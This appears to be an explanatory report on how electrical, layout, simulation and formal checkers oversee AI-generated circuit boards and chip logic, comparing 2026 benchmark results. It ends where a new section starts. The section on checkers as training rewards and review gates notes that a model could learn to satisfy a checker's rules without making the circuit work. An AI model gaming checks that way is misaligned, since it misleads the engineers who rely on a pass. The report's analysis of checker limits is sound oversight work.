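# Automated design checkers as oversight of AI-generated engineering designs

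## What does a design checker check, and what does a pass mean?

A design checker is software that tests a design file against fixed rules, a reference or a simulation, and reports pass or fail before anyone builds it. Engineers use checkers for machine parts, buildings and circuits, but depend on them most in electronics, where mistakes are expensive to correct after manufacture. On a printed circuit board (the flat board that carries a product's components and the copper connections between them), an error found too late means a second manufacturing run. *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of that run at tens of thousands of dollars and the delay at weeks to months. Engineers call the software for drawing, converting and checking circuits electronic design automation, or EDA.

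Large language models now write circuit descriptions and operate EDA tools. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys 115 such systems: one from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. An engineer who receives a design from one of these systems needs to tell whether it is good or only looks plausible, and already has design checkers available. Whether those checkers are adequate depends on what a pass means, which differs from check to check.

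### From specification to factory

A circuit board begins as a specification, a description of what the product must do. An engineer turns it into a schematic, a circuit diagram showing the components and how their pins connect. A connection that joins two or more pins is a net, and the full list of nets is the netlist. Each component's manufacturer publishes a datasheet with pin functions, electrical limits and recommended circuits. The electrical rule check (ERC) tests the schematic for wiring faults. The engineer then places the components and draws the copper tracks, and the design rule check (DRC) tests this physical layout against the board manufacturer's geometric rules. The files then go to the factory.

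A digital chip goes through more steps. Engineers describe its logic in code at register-transfer level (RTL), usually in a language called Verilog. A lint tool scans the code for suspicious constructions, and a simulator runs it with a testbench, a program that feeds in chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Synthesis software then translates the RTL into a netlist of logic gates, and other tools place the gates and route the wires between them. Formal equivalence checking can prove that the gates still compute what the RTL described. Once the wires have positions, parasitic extraction calculates the unwanted resistance and capacitance they add, and static timing analysis uses those figures to check whether signals arrive on time. DRC checks the chip's geometry, and layout versus schematic (LVS) checks whether the layout contains the intended circuit. The final set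 of checks is called signoff, and a chip that passes goes to the foundry, the factory that makes it.

These checks all fall into three kinds: checks of form, comparisons with a reference, and tests of behaviour. Each needs something that people have prepared beforehand.

| Check | Kind | What it tests | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC | Form | Pin connections in a schematic | Pin types and a table of permitted connections |
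| DRC | Form | Widths, gaps and coverage in a layout | The manufacturer's rules, written as code |
| LVS | Comparison | Whether the layout contains the circuit in the netlist | A correct netlist |
| Formal equivalence checking | Comparison | Whether two designs always give the same outputs | A correct reference design |
| Simulation with a testbench | Behaviour | Outputs for chosen inputs | A specification, test inputs and expected outputs |
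| Static timing analysis | Behaviour | Whether signals arrive on time | Timing constraints and delay figures |

### Checks of form

Electrical rule checking (ERC) uses a table of which types of pin may be connected. Every pin in the schematic has a declared type, such as input, output, bidirectional, power input or passive (the type for resistors and connectors). In KiCad, an open-source program for designing circuit boards, the table marks each pair of types as allowed, a warning or an error. Connecting two outputs is an error by default, because one could push the wire to a high voltage while the other pulls it low. Altium, a commercial program, has a similar table. Separate rules flag pins with no connection and inputs that nothing drives. None of these checks involves electrical calculation. In *A Love Letter to... KiCAD ERC*, the engineer Eve Redero describes ERC as a set of heuristics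 and compares it to compiler warnings.

According to KiCad's manual, ERC is "imperfect and cannot detect all errors", and its quality depends on how carefully people declare pin properties. By Redero's count, just over half of the pins in KiCad's standard library are declared as bidirectional and about 2% as outputs. One of Redero's own boards came back from manufacture with the transmit and receive lines of a serial port swapped, so nobody could load software onto it. ERC would have found two outputs on one wire and reported an error if the transmit pins had been declared as outputs.

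DRC measures the shapes in a layout, which is a stack of drawings, one for each layer of material. It computes overlaps, widths and distances and compares them with limits. In the sample script in *Design Rule Checks (DRC) Basics*, from the manual of the open-source layout tool KLayout, one line flags metal narrower than 0.7 micrometres and the next flags gaps under 0.4 micrometres. Real rule sets are much longer. *Precheck (Minimal) DRC rules*, from IHP, a German research institute that makes chips, lists 112 rules in its minimal set alone. Wires on the lowest metal layer must be at least 0.16 micrometres wide and 0.18 micrometres apart, and metal must cover between 35% and 60% of that layer. These rules describe what the factory can make reliably. They don't cover what the circuit is for, so a layout that follows every rule passes even if it is the wrong circuit.

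### Comparisons with a reference

LVS catches many of the wrong layouts that DRC passes. The software first rebuilds a circuit from the shapes in the layout. It records a transistor wherever gate material crosses active silicon, and it merges touching conductors into one net. It then treats the rebuilt and reference netlists as graphs (networks of points and links) and tries to pair every device and net in one with a counterpart in the other.

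To pair nets, the algorithm characterises each one by the nets one transistor away and the terminals that lead to them, according to KLayout's *LVS Compare*. It pairs the unambiguous nets first, and each pair helps to settle others. Where symmetry leaves several possibilities, it tries one and backs out if a contradiction follows. This method scales well. In Silicon Sprint AUC's *Module 4*, part of a course on chip design with open-source tools, LVS matches an encryption block of roughly 135,000 cells with its reference.

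An LVS match shows only that the layout is faithful to the netlist. Illinois Institute of Technology's *LVS (layout vs. Schematic) using Gemini* describes the reference as a netlist "that is assumed to be correct". If the netlist contains the wrong circuit, a layout with the same wrong circuit will pass. KLayout's comparison also ignores net names by default except to resolve ambiguities, so a chip whose external contact pads are connected to the wrong nets can still match unless the engineer adds a check on the labels.

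Formal equivalence checking tests whether two designs compute the same thing, even if they are wired differently. The tool turns both into logical formulas and searches for an input on which their outputs differ. If it proves that no such input exists, the designs agree for all permitted inputs, although for circuits with memory the proof sometimes covers only a set number of clock steps. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee et al., 2026) describes this as a stronger notion of correctness than simulation gives, but one that takes more computation and needs a "golden" design to compare against. The original circuit serves as this reference when a model rewrites it to be smaller or faster, but there is usually no reference when a model writes a new circuit from a specification. Benchmarks avoid this problem by setting tasks that already have a solution.

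### Tests of behaviour

Simulation is the usual way to test new RTL. In VerilogEval, a benchmark of 156 tasks that Collini and colleagues used, a design counts as correct if its outputs match those of a reference solution across a fixed set of test inputs. Simulation's weakness is that it can usually try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, so a million tests try about one pair in 18 trillion. That is enough to catch a badly wrong adder, which gives wrong answers for almost all inputs, but it can miss errors that appear only on rare inputs. Circuits with memory are even harder to test because their outputs also depend on past inputs.

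Static timing analysis checks whether signals in a digital chip arrive on time, without using test inputs. Registers in the chip store values at each tick of a clock, and a signal that leaves one register has to pass through gates and wires and reach the next in time for the following tick. The software adds up the delays along every such path and subtracts the arrival time from the latest time allowed. The difference is the slack, and negative slack means that the signal is late. A separate calculation catches signals that arrive too early. In Silicon Sprint AUC's encryption block, the clock ticks every 25 nanoseconds. The course runs the analysis for nine combinations of manufacturing variation, temperature and voltage, and the smallest slack in any of them is 0.97 nanoseconds.

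Engineers write the constraints that set the time allowed, and the analysis is only as complete as those constraints. Altera's *Report Unconstrained Paths Command*, from the manual of a maker of programmable chips, states that the software does not analyse a path without a constraint and therefore cannot report whether it meets its timing. Even if every path inside the chip is constrained, the values may be wrong, as AMD's *No Clock and Unconstrained Internal Endpoints* (2025) warns. If the encryption block had to run with a 20-nanosecond clock in the real product and the engineer had typed 25, the report would show no problems, but the tightest path would be about 4 nanoseconds late.

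### Designs that pass and designs that work

Imagine all the designs that an engineer or an AI system might produce for some task. Some of them pass the checker. Some of them work, in the sense that the built object would do its job in the conditions where people use it. With a perfect checker these two sets would be the same. With a real one they only overlap, and three terms describe the mismatch:

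- A false pass is a design that the checker accepts although it would not do its job.
- A false alarm is a rejection, or a reported error, on a design that would work.
- The catch rate is the number of broken designs that the checker rejects, divided by the number of all broken designs.

False alarms are common enough in ERC that KiCad's manual describes one. When power enters the board through a connector, whose pins have the type passive, ERC reports that nothing supplies the chips, even if the wiring is right. The engineer silences the error by attaching a flag that marks the net as powered. Redero shows that once a net has this flag, ERC no longer reports a supply that really is missing.

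How far to trust a pass depends on the share of submitted designs that are broken, as well as on the checker's catch rate. Suppose a checker catches 90% of broken designs and never raises a false alarm. If it receives 1,000 designs of which 100 are broken, it passes 910, and 10 of those (about 1%) are broken. If 800 of the 1,000 are broken, the same checker passes 280, and 80 of those (about 29%) are broken. A team that replaces careful engineers with a prolific and unreliable generator therefore gets less assurance from a pass. The catch rate may also drop if the generator makes mistakes that the rule writers didn't anticipate.

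A checker can apply its rules correctly and still pass a bad design. A blank schematic passes ERC because it has no unconnected pins or clashing outputs. A more realistic example is a 3.3-volt output wired to an input that tolerates only 1.8 volts, an error that Dumont and colleagues say can damage a component. ERC's table treats this as an ordinary connection between an output and an input.

What a pass means also depends on which checks somebody ran. LibreLane, the open-source chip design flow that the course uses, has formal equivalence checking off by default (*Built-in Flows and their Configuration Variables*). In the course's example, the timing report still lists two signals that change too slowly and one overloaded output after a round of repairs. Silicon Sprint AUC declares the design ready for the physical checks anyway, and the closing summary shows passes for DRC, LVS and one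 other manufacturing check.

### A worked example: the reset pin

Dumont and colleagues illustrate the limits of ERC with the reset pin of a microcontroller, a small computer on a chip. ERC confirms that the pin is connected, but not that it is connected to the reset circuit shown in the datasheet.

The ESP32-S3, a widely used microcontroller, is an example. A high voltage on its reset pin switches the chip on, and a low voltage resets it. The *ESP Hardware Design Guidelines* from Espressif, the manufacturer, forbid leaving the pin unconnected and require at least 50 microseconds for the power supply to stabilise before the pin goes high. To get that delay, they recommend a resistor, usually 10,000 ohms, and a capacitor of 1 microfarad. The supply charges the capacitor through the resistor, so the voltage on the pin rises gradually. The time scale of that rise is resistance times capacitance,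 here 10 milliseconds. If the supply came on instantly, the pin would take about 2.9 milliseconds to reach a quarter of the supply voltage, the level below which the chip stays in reset. This is far longer than the required 50 microseconds.

If the resistor is mistakenly 10 ohms, the time constant shrinks to 10 microseconds, the pin reaches a quarter of the supply voltage after about 3 microseconds, and the chip may try to start before its power is steady. If the resistor has the right value but is connected to ground instead of the supply, the pin never goes high and the chip never starts. KiCad's ERC reports no error on the pin in either faulty circuit or in the correct one, because it counts a passive pin as driving an input, and a resistor's pins are passive.

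The requirement exists only in the manufacturer's document, which changes over time. In July 2026 Espressif raised the recommended capacitor from 0.1 to 1 microfarad, but the ERC rules stayed the same. Even the recommended circuit can fail if the supply rises slowly or fluctuates, as in solar-powered equipment. For those cases Espressif advises additions such as a separate reset chip. The same schematic may therefore work in one product and fail in another.

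A simulation could expose the bad resistor if someone modelled the supply and wrote a test for the delay. Dumont and colleagues argue more generally that ERC, DRC and simulation only catch problems that an engineer has already anticipated. They work for a company that sells DRCY, an AI reviewer of schematics, so they have a reason to emphasise what these checks miss. Redero's experience is some evidence against their view, since better use of ERC could have prevented all three of the faults that Redero describes from manufactured boards. But ERC could have caught the swapped serial lines only if someone had thought to change the pin types first.

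### Reward and review gate

People who build AI design systems use checkers for oversight in two ways. The first is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model doesn't need to be shown a correct answer. VeriReason, a Verilog-writing model that Collini and colleagues tested, learned this way from testbench results. The second is as a review gate, which a design may pass only if the checker accepts it. IHP, for example, uses its minimal rule set to reject layouts before manufacture. Liu and colleagues describe a gate that keeps an AI-optimised netlist out of the next design stage if it fails equivalence checking. A false pass at a gate lets through one bad design, which a later check or an engineer may still stop, whereas a false pass in training makes the model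 more likely to produce similar designs.

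## What do rule checks catch and miss on AI-designed circuit boards?

In 2026 several research groups had language models design circuit boards and graded the results with software. Most stopped at the schematic, and one went on to the finished layout. Their best scores ranged from under 5% to over 90%, even though the models were released within months of each other, so the scores depend heavily on what each grader accepts.

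### What the rules catch

The most detailed record of rejected designs comes from Zou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PCBSchemaGen*. Their system asks a language model for a short Python program that lists a circuit's components and connects their pins, and it turns that program into a KiCad schematic. A checker then applies five layers of rules, in this order:

- The electrical layer checks that supply and ground are not joined and that power can reach every pin that needs it. In one case it rejected a voltage regulator whose enable pin sat on a wire that led nowhere.
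- The power layer holds rules for high-power switching circuits, such as a resistor between a driver chip and the transistor it switches.
- The role layer gives every pin one of 32 roles and rejects incompatible connections. It caught a driver whose outputs for the upper and lower transistors were swapped.
- The template layer looks for the companion parts that a type of chip normally needs. It caught a current sensor without its filter capacitor.
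- The topology layer looks for five standard circuit shapes. It caught a power converter with its inductor on the wrong net.

Ordinary ERC has no equivalent of the last four layers because it has no information about what each pin is for. Zou and colleagues get that information from datasheets. A language model reads the pin table, assigns each pin a role and fills in the constraints, and people then correct its entries. In an audit of 482 pins, the model's role assignments scored 0.91 before correction and 0.99 after, on a scale where 1 means no wrong or missing entries.

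The tests covered 227 tasks, 62 written by experts and 165 taken from open-source hardware. The analysis covers 14,858 failed trials. The electrical layer stopped about 70% of them overall, ranging from 47% to 73% depending on the benchmark and the difficulty. Another 8% to 18% failed earlier because the program didn't run. The deeper layers stopped the rest, but their shares understate what they can find because each failed design counts only at the first layer it fails. For example, a circuit with a floating supply pin and a swapped driver appears only as an electrical failure.

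Basic wiring faults are common in AI-written schematics, especially those from weaker models, and simple rules find them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ended with a passing design in 94.0% of its trials on the expert-written tasks and 79.3% on the open-source ones, whereas the smallest model, InternLM3-8B, did so in 12.7% and 2.3%.

### How much error messages help

Those pass rates include revisions. In each trial, the model writes a design and, if the checker rejects it, can revise it up to three times using the error messages. On the expert-written tasks, the average pass rate across 11 models rose from 39.2% on the first attempt to 65.6% with revisions. On the open-source tasks, the average across nine models rose from 16.7% to 38.7%.

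Some of that gain comes from having four tries. To separate this from the effect of the messages, Zou and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 4 31B four independent attempts at each task without messages. At least one attempt passed in 60.5% of cases, compared with 81.3% with messages and revision. On the hard tasks the difference was much larger, 6.7% compared with 47.1%.

The model's pass rate depended on how specific the checker's message was. When the message said only that the design had failed, the pass rate was 57.7%, no better than with independent attempts. Adding the category of the fault raised it to 60.4%. It reached 81.3% only when the message named the pin.

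The checker also gives each design a score from 0 to 1, which helps the system choose which earlier attempt to revise. A design that fails at the electrical layer scores between 0.3 and 0.4, with fewer errors giving a higher score. The formula counts at most ten errors, so the regulator with the floating enable pin, which had one error, scored 0.3 + 0.1 × (1 − 1/10) = 0.39. Replacing this graded score with a simple pass or fail lowered Gemma's pass rate from 78.0% to 72.7% on a subset of 20 tasks.

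These gains are all in passing the checker, since the same program produces the error messages and decides whether a design passes. A model could learn from the messages how to satisfy a rule without making the circuit work. A separate test is needed to determine whether the passing designs are good.

### Schematics that pass and are still wrong

Zou and colleagues asked a circuit-board designer with more than ten years of experience, who had no part in the project, to judge 300 generated schematics without seeing the checker's results. Of the 150 the checker had accepted, the designer found 10 faulty, a false-pass share of 6.7% (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 11.8%). Of the 150 it had rejected, the designer considered 4 fine.

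This is good agreement, but the sample, unlike a strong model's real output, contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected designs. If GPT-5.4's passes are false as often as those in the sample, about 6 of every 100 trials on the expert-written tasks would end in a broken design that the checker accepts, and about another 6 in one that it rejects. The checker would therefore catch only about half of the broken designs that remain after revision.

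The electrical layer alone does worse than the full checker. In a separate test, it accepted 98.3% of easy designs, while the full checker accepted 88.1%. For medium and hard designs, the rates were 84.9% and 72.4%. Zou and colleagues treat these gaps of 10 to 13 points as the electrical layer's false passes. If so, it caught about 14% of the easy designs that the full checker rejected and about 55% of the harder ones. These figures assume the full checker is always right, but it also has false passes.

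*pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026) used a different standard, agreement with a known good circuit. In this system, a model looks up parts and datasheets, writes the circuit as code and runs KiCad's ERC. A second AI agent then reviews the schematic against the request, and any errors go back for repair. The final design counts as correct only if a comparison program matches it to the reference circuit, apart from optional parts and interchangeable pins.

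The best model tested, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded in 90% of runs on 20 tasks (a pass@1 of 0.90) and solved every task at least once in five runs. It succeeded in every run on the basic and easy tasks, 91% of runs on the medium ones, and 72% on the hard ones. The comparison program seems trustworthy. Across 400 runs by four models, it never approved a circuit that a human expert considered broken, but it rejected 10 that the expert considered working.

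The expert judged 115 of the 400 final circuits not to work. They had come out of a process that already included ERC and an AI review. Some may have left it by reaching the limit on repair rounds, so not all of them are false passes, but the faults are mostly of a kind that ERC's table of pin types doesn't cover:

| Fault | Share of the 115 failed circuits |
|---|---|
| Supporting part missing, unnecessary or of the wrong kind | 59.1% |
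| Wrong connection between parts of the circuit | 40.0% |
| Supporting part with the wrong value | 33.9% |
| Wrong arrangement around a part, such as reversed polarity | 27.0% |
| Configurable part set up wrongly | 22.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a circuit can have several faults. ERC misses wrong values, as in the reset-pin example. Wrong values account for all the failures on one of the basic tasks, which asks for two resistors that scale a 5-volt sensor signal down to 3.3 volts.

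Tasks with more components in their reference circuits failed more often, with a correlation of 0.86 between component count and failure rate. Failed runs used a median of about 355,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 135,000 for working ones. King and colleagues think this reflects longer repair attempts on harder tasks. They don't report how the system performs without its repair loop, so their results can't show how much the loop helps.

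In *CircuitLM*, Al Hasan, Raiyan and colleagues (2026) compared rule checks with an AI judge. They used 100 prompts to ask five models for circuits built around small computers such as the Arduino. Their own rule engine checked for short circuits, mismatched voltages, floating inputs and missing protective parts. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether each circuit would do its job. The rule engine passed 83% to 88% of each model's circuits, while the judge passed 21% to 53%.

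If the judge is right, at least 40% of the circuits that the rules passed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the five models, were false passes. For Llama 3.3 70B the figure is at least 75%. The difference was greatest on the hardest prompts, where the rules passed 88% of Llama's circuits and the judge passed 2%. The rule engine's pass rate hardly changed with difficulty. Harder prompts bring in more communication links and shared pins, where many of the faults it overlooked occur:

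- serial lines connected transmit to transmit, the fault that ruined one of Redero's boards
- wrongly routed data lines to memory chips and sensors
- missing pull-up resistors, which hold a shared data line at a high voltage when no chip is using it
- motor or dimmer control assigned to a pin that can't produce the required pulses, or to one already in use
- a relay that needs 5 volts driven from a 3.3-volt output

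An AI judge also makes mistakes. Three engineers reviewed a sample of the judge's findings, and the agreement score was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But Al Hasan and colleagues used only one judge, and they neither simulated nor built the circuits.

With a richer parts library, a rule engine could catch most of the five faults. The CircuitLM engine already had some rules about pull-up resistors and pulse-capable pins, but they evidently didn't cover enough cases. The checker from Zou and colleagues catches similar faults because someone had recorded what each pin does. A rule engine would still need the user's request to detect that a correctly wired sensor is the wrong sensor.

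### A test of the whole board

*EDA Bench* (2026), an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tests whether AI agents can both design a schematic and turn it into a layout. Its 35 tasks are based on public hardware projects, from small connector boards to large carrier boards for computer modules. For each task, the agent gets a prompt, a working copy of KiCad and, in the main runs, web access, and must deliver a complete KiCad project with all the copper tracks in place.

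The grader then works through seven steps:

1. It finds the project and reads the files.
2. It runs KiCad's ERC and DRC.
3. It extracts the connectors, pads, nets and copper tracks from the layout.
4. It matches the board's connectors with a "contract", a file that lists the external connections the board must have, the signals to apply and the measurements to expect.
5. It sets up a simulation in ngspice, an open-source circuit simulator, with test signals at the connectors and allowance for the electrical effects of the tracks.
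6. It compares the results with the contract and looks for severe faults.
7. It combines everything into a score from 0 to 1.

An agent may use a different circuit inside the board, as long as the board behaves correctly at its connectors. Partly correct boards earn partial credit, but a severe fault, such as a short circuit or swapped connector pins, caps the score. The overall result is an average in which the hardest tasks count five times as much as the easiest.

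*EDA Bench* tests its grader with several kinds of control. All 35 original human designs scored 1.0, and versions with the essential circuitry removed never scored above 0.15. The grader also responded as intended to 162 boards deliberately damaged with faults such as unrouted nets, isolated pads and signals tied to ground. On a USB board, renaming the connectors left the score at 1.0, a reasonable change in track width kept it at 0.85 or more, and implausibly thin tracks lowered it to 0.35 or less.

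Six configurations took the test, and the results date from May 2026:

| Model and reasoning effort | Weighted score | Projects built |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, low | 1.24% | 31 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 2.79% | 35 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 2.93% | 11 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 4.58% | 21 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 1.13% | 1 of 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 0.00% | 0 of 35 |

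"Built" means only that the grader could read and evaluate the project. GPT-5.5 at medium effort built every project but scored 2.79%, because nearly all of its boards failed most of the functional tests. At extra high effort, it built 14 fewer projects but scored higher. At that setting, it scored 13.75% on the medium-difficulty tasks and 2.00% on the most difficult. Each configuration ran through the tasks once, so small differences may be due to chance.

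These scores are averages with caps, so a score of 4.58% doesn't mean that 4.58% of the boards would work. The scores may also be somewhat too harsh. In the controls, the grader accepts the original designs and slight variations on them, but no control is a working board with a substantially different circuit, so the grader's false alarm rate on such boards is unknown. Controls for swapped connector pins were still experimental in May, even though wrong pin mapping is one of the faults the grader reported most often.

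Web access also affects what the test measures, because the original projects are public and an agent can find one and adapt it. In six further runs without web access, GPT-5.5 and smaller or older related models produced no readable project. The paper takes this as a sign that its standard setup depends on finding public designs, not as a measure of what the models can do unaided.

Even a design with a perfect score could have undetected problems, because the simulation uses generic chip models and the grader doesn't test heat, electrical safety, the order in which power supplies switch on or compliance with high-speed communication standards.

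### Which faults ERC or DRC could flag

The ICML abstract of *EDA Bench* describes the general problem as boards that are "parseable or plausible" but not electrically functional. Ordinary checks could catch some of the faults that cause this. The table sorts the faults the grader found by what it would take to detect them.

| Fault found | Could a standard run flag it? | What else the check would need |
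|---|---|---|
| Tracks of different nets touch | Yes, DRC | Nothing |
| A chip lacks power or ground | Usually, ERC | Correctly declared pin types |
| A connector pad leads nowhere | Sometimes, ERC or DRC | A statement that the board uses that pin |
| A required net is in two separate pieces | Only if the schematic shows it as one net, DRC | A list of pins that must be connected |
| A high-speed pair of tracks is missing or badly routed | Only the routing, DRC | The names of the pairs and their limits |
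| A connector pin carries the wrong signal | No | The intended signal for each pin |
| The circuitry for the board's main function is missing | No | A description of that function |

An electrical rule check (ERC) misses a wrong signal on a connector pin because such pins are classed as passive. It also misses absent circuitry because it checks only what is on the schematic, which is why a blank schematic passes.

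*EDA Bench* runs ERC and DRC as part of its grading but doesn't report how many of the low-scoring boards passed them, so the checks' catch rate can't be calculated from it. The list of most common faults for GPT-5.5 at extra high effort begins with split nets and isolated pads, which DRC or ERC can often flag. The agents could have run both checks in KiCad before submitting, so part of the failure was not running them or not acting on the results. The list for the medium-effort configuration, which built every board, begins with wrong connector mapping and missing functions. Acting on ERC and DRC reports would not have fixed those faults.

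The contracts make such faults detectable, but someone has to write the contracts. Each task needed a source design, a reference project, a contract and a set of control boards, and the paper gives the work of preparing these as the reason it has only 35 tasks. A team designing a new product has no existing board to derive a contract from, so its engineers would have to specify the connectors, signals and expected measurements themselves.

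### Static checks and simulation

*HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) also specifies in advance what each circuit should do, for 300 tasks from open-source projects. (Fan Cui and colleagues used the same name for an unrelated benchmark in which AI agents repair bugs in hardware code.) The models receive a description of the circuit and structured data from its components' datasheets. They divide the circuit into modules, choose parts, connect each module and then join everything into one netlist. They do not lay out the board or revise their work after an error.

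A static check and a dynamic test follow. The static check compares the pin connections with rules prepared for that particular design, so it is more demanding than ordinary ERC. The dynamic test runs the circuit in LTspice, a widely used simulator, inside a test program that experts built around a working version of the circuit. To pass, the circuit must keep voltages and currents at the test points within set limits.

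| Model | Static checks | Simulation | Fully correct designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.73% | 67.92% | 8.15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.17% | 57.92% | 6.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.30% | 60.00% | 5.16% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 74.78% | 54.17% | 5.12% |
| Qwen3-Max | 69.59% | 60.21% | 5.03% |
| Grok-4 | 63.46% | 51.67% | 4.4% |

Scores average 71.84% on the static checks and 58.65% in simulation. In Qiu and colleagues' tables, all six models do worse in simulation than on the static checks, although they write at one point that most do better. The gap varies by product type. For industrial circuits, which mostly use standard communication and driver parts, the averages are close, at 83.05% and 81.67%. For internet-connected devices, they are 75.28% and 45.00%.

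The first two columns probably count individual checkpoints, of which each design has many. If 77.73% of Claude's designs had passed the static check and 67.92% had passed simulation, at least 45% would have passed both, but the last column is lower than that. A design with ten independent checkpoints, each with a 78% chance of passing, would pass all ten only about 8% of the time. Full correctness also requires the whole system to work without manual changes, which may exclude further designs.

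AI-generated designs can therefore score high on a list of checks even when very few of the boards are usable. One wrong connection is enough to ruin a schematic, so an engineer learns almost nothing about whether it will work from seeing that it passed three-quarters of its checks. The static rules also flag some valid designs as errors. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can be designed in many valid ways and that no single rule covers them all.

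Models almost always connect pins correctly when the name shows the purpose, such as CLK for a clock or RST for reset. They do much worse with pins that can serve several functions, and with chips that have several ground pins that all need connecting. ERC can easily find many missing ground connections. Catching a conflict over a multi-purpose pin requires a checker with rules for which functions exclude one another, and Qiu and colleagues added a rule that locks a pin once the design has assigned it a function.

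### Comparing the scores

In three of these studies the developers of a design system tested their own system, while EDA Bench and HWE-Bench mainly compare models from AI companies. They also asked for different things and graded them differently:

| Study | Who ran it | What the AI delivers | What decides the result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University | Schematic, with revisions | Five layers of rules | 94.3% on expert-written tasks |
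| King and colleagues | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Bosch Sensortec | Schematic, with revisions | Match with a reference | 90% |
| Al Hasan and colleagues | The system's developers | Wiring of components | Rule engine, then AI judge | 88% by rules, 53% by judge |
| Qiu and colleagues | Guangdong University of Finance and Economics and Shandong University | Netlist | Design-specific rules and simulation | 8.15% |
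| *EDA Bench* | Anonymous | Complete board layout | Simulated behaviour at the connectors | 4.58% (average score) |

GPT-5.4 passed 94.0% of its trials in Zou and colleagues' study, while its successor, GPT-5.5, scored at most 4.58% on EDA Bench. Differences between the tests surely explain most of this gap. GPT-5.4 had a prepared parts library, error messages that identified the faulty pin, and a grader that applied the same rules as those messages. GPT-5.5 had to draw every track itself and meet a contract it couldn't see.

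The models in these studies are also no longer the best available. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 83.9% on EEBench, another electronics benchmark, in a November 2026 snapshot. That score can't be compared directly with the 4.58% on EDA Bench because the tests differ, but it is a reason not to treat the May results as the current limit of AI board design.

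OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra* shows the model working on a board design in KiCad, as one of its demonstrations of the model operating ordinary software. OpenAI chose the example, and a footnote says the clips are edited excerpts. The text reports no ERC or DRC results and no measurements from a manufactured board. Zou and colleagues report one physical test, of a prototype 5,000-watt power converter whose schematic their system generated. The prototype worked the first time it was switched on, but a human engineer had placed the components and routed the tracks.

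## How much does a passed simulation or proof say about AI-written chip logic?

Digital logic allows stronger checks than a circuit board does because its signals are ones and zeros. A program can simulate a block of logic with little compute and can sometimes prove that it matches another design for every possible input. Much AI-written register-transfer level (RTL) code is never checked that thoroughly, and people use the word "pass" for anything from code that compiles to code backed by a mathematical proof.

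### Five checks in order of strength

A block that should output the larger of two numbers might have its comparison reversed, so that it outputs the smaller. The code would still compile, pass a lint check, and synthesize into gates, but the first test that compares its output with the right answer would expose the fault.

| Check | Faults it removes | A fault that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Syntax errors and undeclared signals | An output with no assigned value in one case |
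| Lint | Missing cases, mismatched widths, signals that nothing drives | A loop whose length depends on the data |
| Synthesis | Code that a simulator can run but gates can't implement | A reversed comparison |
| Testbench | Wrong outputs for the inputs it tries | A wrong output for an untried input |
| Formal equivalence checking | Differences from the reference, within the limits of the proof | An error that the reference shares |

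The first three checks can be run without knowing what the block is for, and they seem to add little once a model can compile and simulate its code. In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026) ran four models as agents with a compiler and a simulator, then added a lint tool and a synthesis tool. Adding these two tools changed the models' pass rates by between −1.1 and +2.2 percentage points.

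Simulation was a much better sign of success. With all the tools available, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ran a simulation in 61.0% of its correct runs and 34.7% of its incorrect ones. This is only a correlation, since easier designs may also be easier to simulate. GLM-4.7 simulated in 96.7% of its runs with the basic tools and still solved fewer tasks than Gemini, apparently because it didn't make good use of the results.

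In *REFORGE*, Hossain, Paria and colleagues (2026) asked three models to repair a fault in one block of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. Of 82 candidate repairs, compilation rejected 10 for invalid syntax, the functional checks rejected another 15, and the remaining 57 passed both stages.

### What random tests miss

A block with two 32-bit inputs has 2^64 possible input pairs, about 18 quintillion. If a fault appears on a fraction p of them, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to four possible faults.

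| The output is wrong when ... | Share of input pairs | Chance that 1,000 tests find it | Chance that 1 million tests find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the last 8 bits of the first input are all ones | 1 in 256 | 98% | Almost certain |
| the last 16 bits of the first input are all ones | 1 in 65,536 | 1.5% | Almost certain |
| the first input is zero | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 4.3 million | 1 in 4,300 |
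| the inputs are one particular pair | 1 in 18 quintillion | 1 in 18 quadrillion | 1 in 18 trillion |

Even at a million tests per second, trying every pair would take about 585,000 years. Engineers therefore add hand-picked inputs, such as zero and the largest possible number, where faults often occur. One such test finds the fault in the third row. Hand-picked tests will miss the fault in the last row unless somebody has a reason to try that exact pair.

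In a block with memory, a fault may appear only after a long sequence of inputs. An 8-bit counter takes 256 clock cycles to count from 0 to 255 and back to 0. If a random testbench resets the counter in 5% of cycles, the chance of 256 cycles in a row without a reset is 0.95^256, or about 1 in 500,000. The tests could run for a long time without checking what happens when the counter wraps around. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChipBench* that the testbenches in VerilogEval toggle the reset signal often. Their own test generator holds reset for the first 20 cycles and then leaves the design running.

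A test must also compare the affected output with the correct value. Verification engineers measure coverage, the share of a design's lines, branches and signal changes that their tests exercise. A testbench can reach 100% coverage without checking any outputs.

### The gap between testbench and proof

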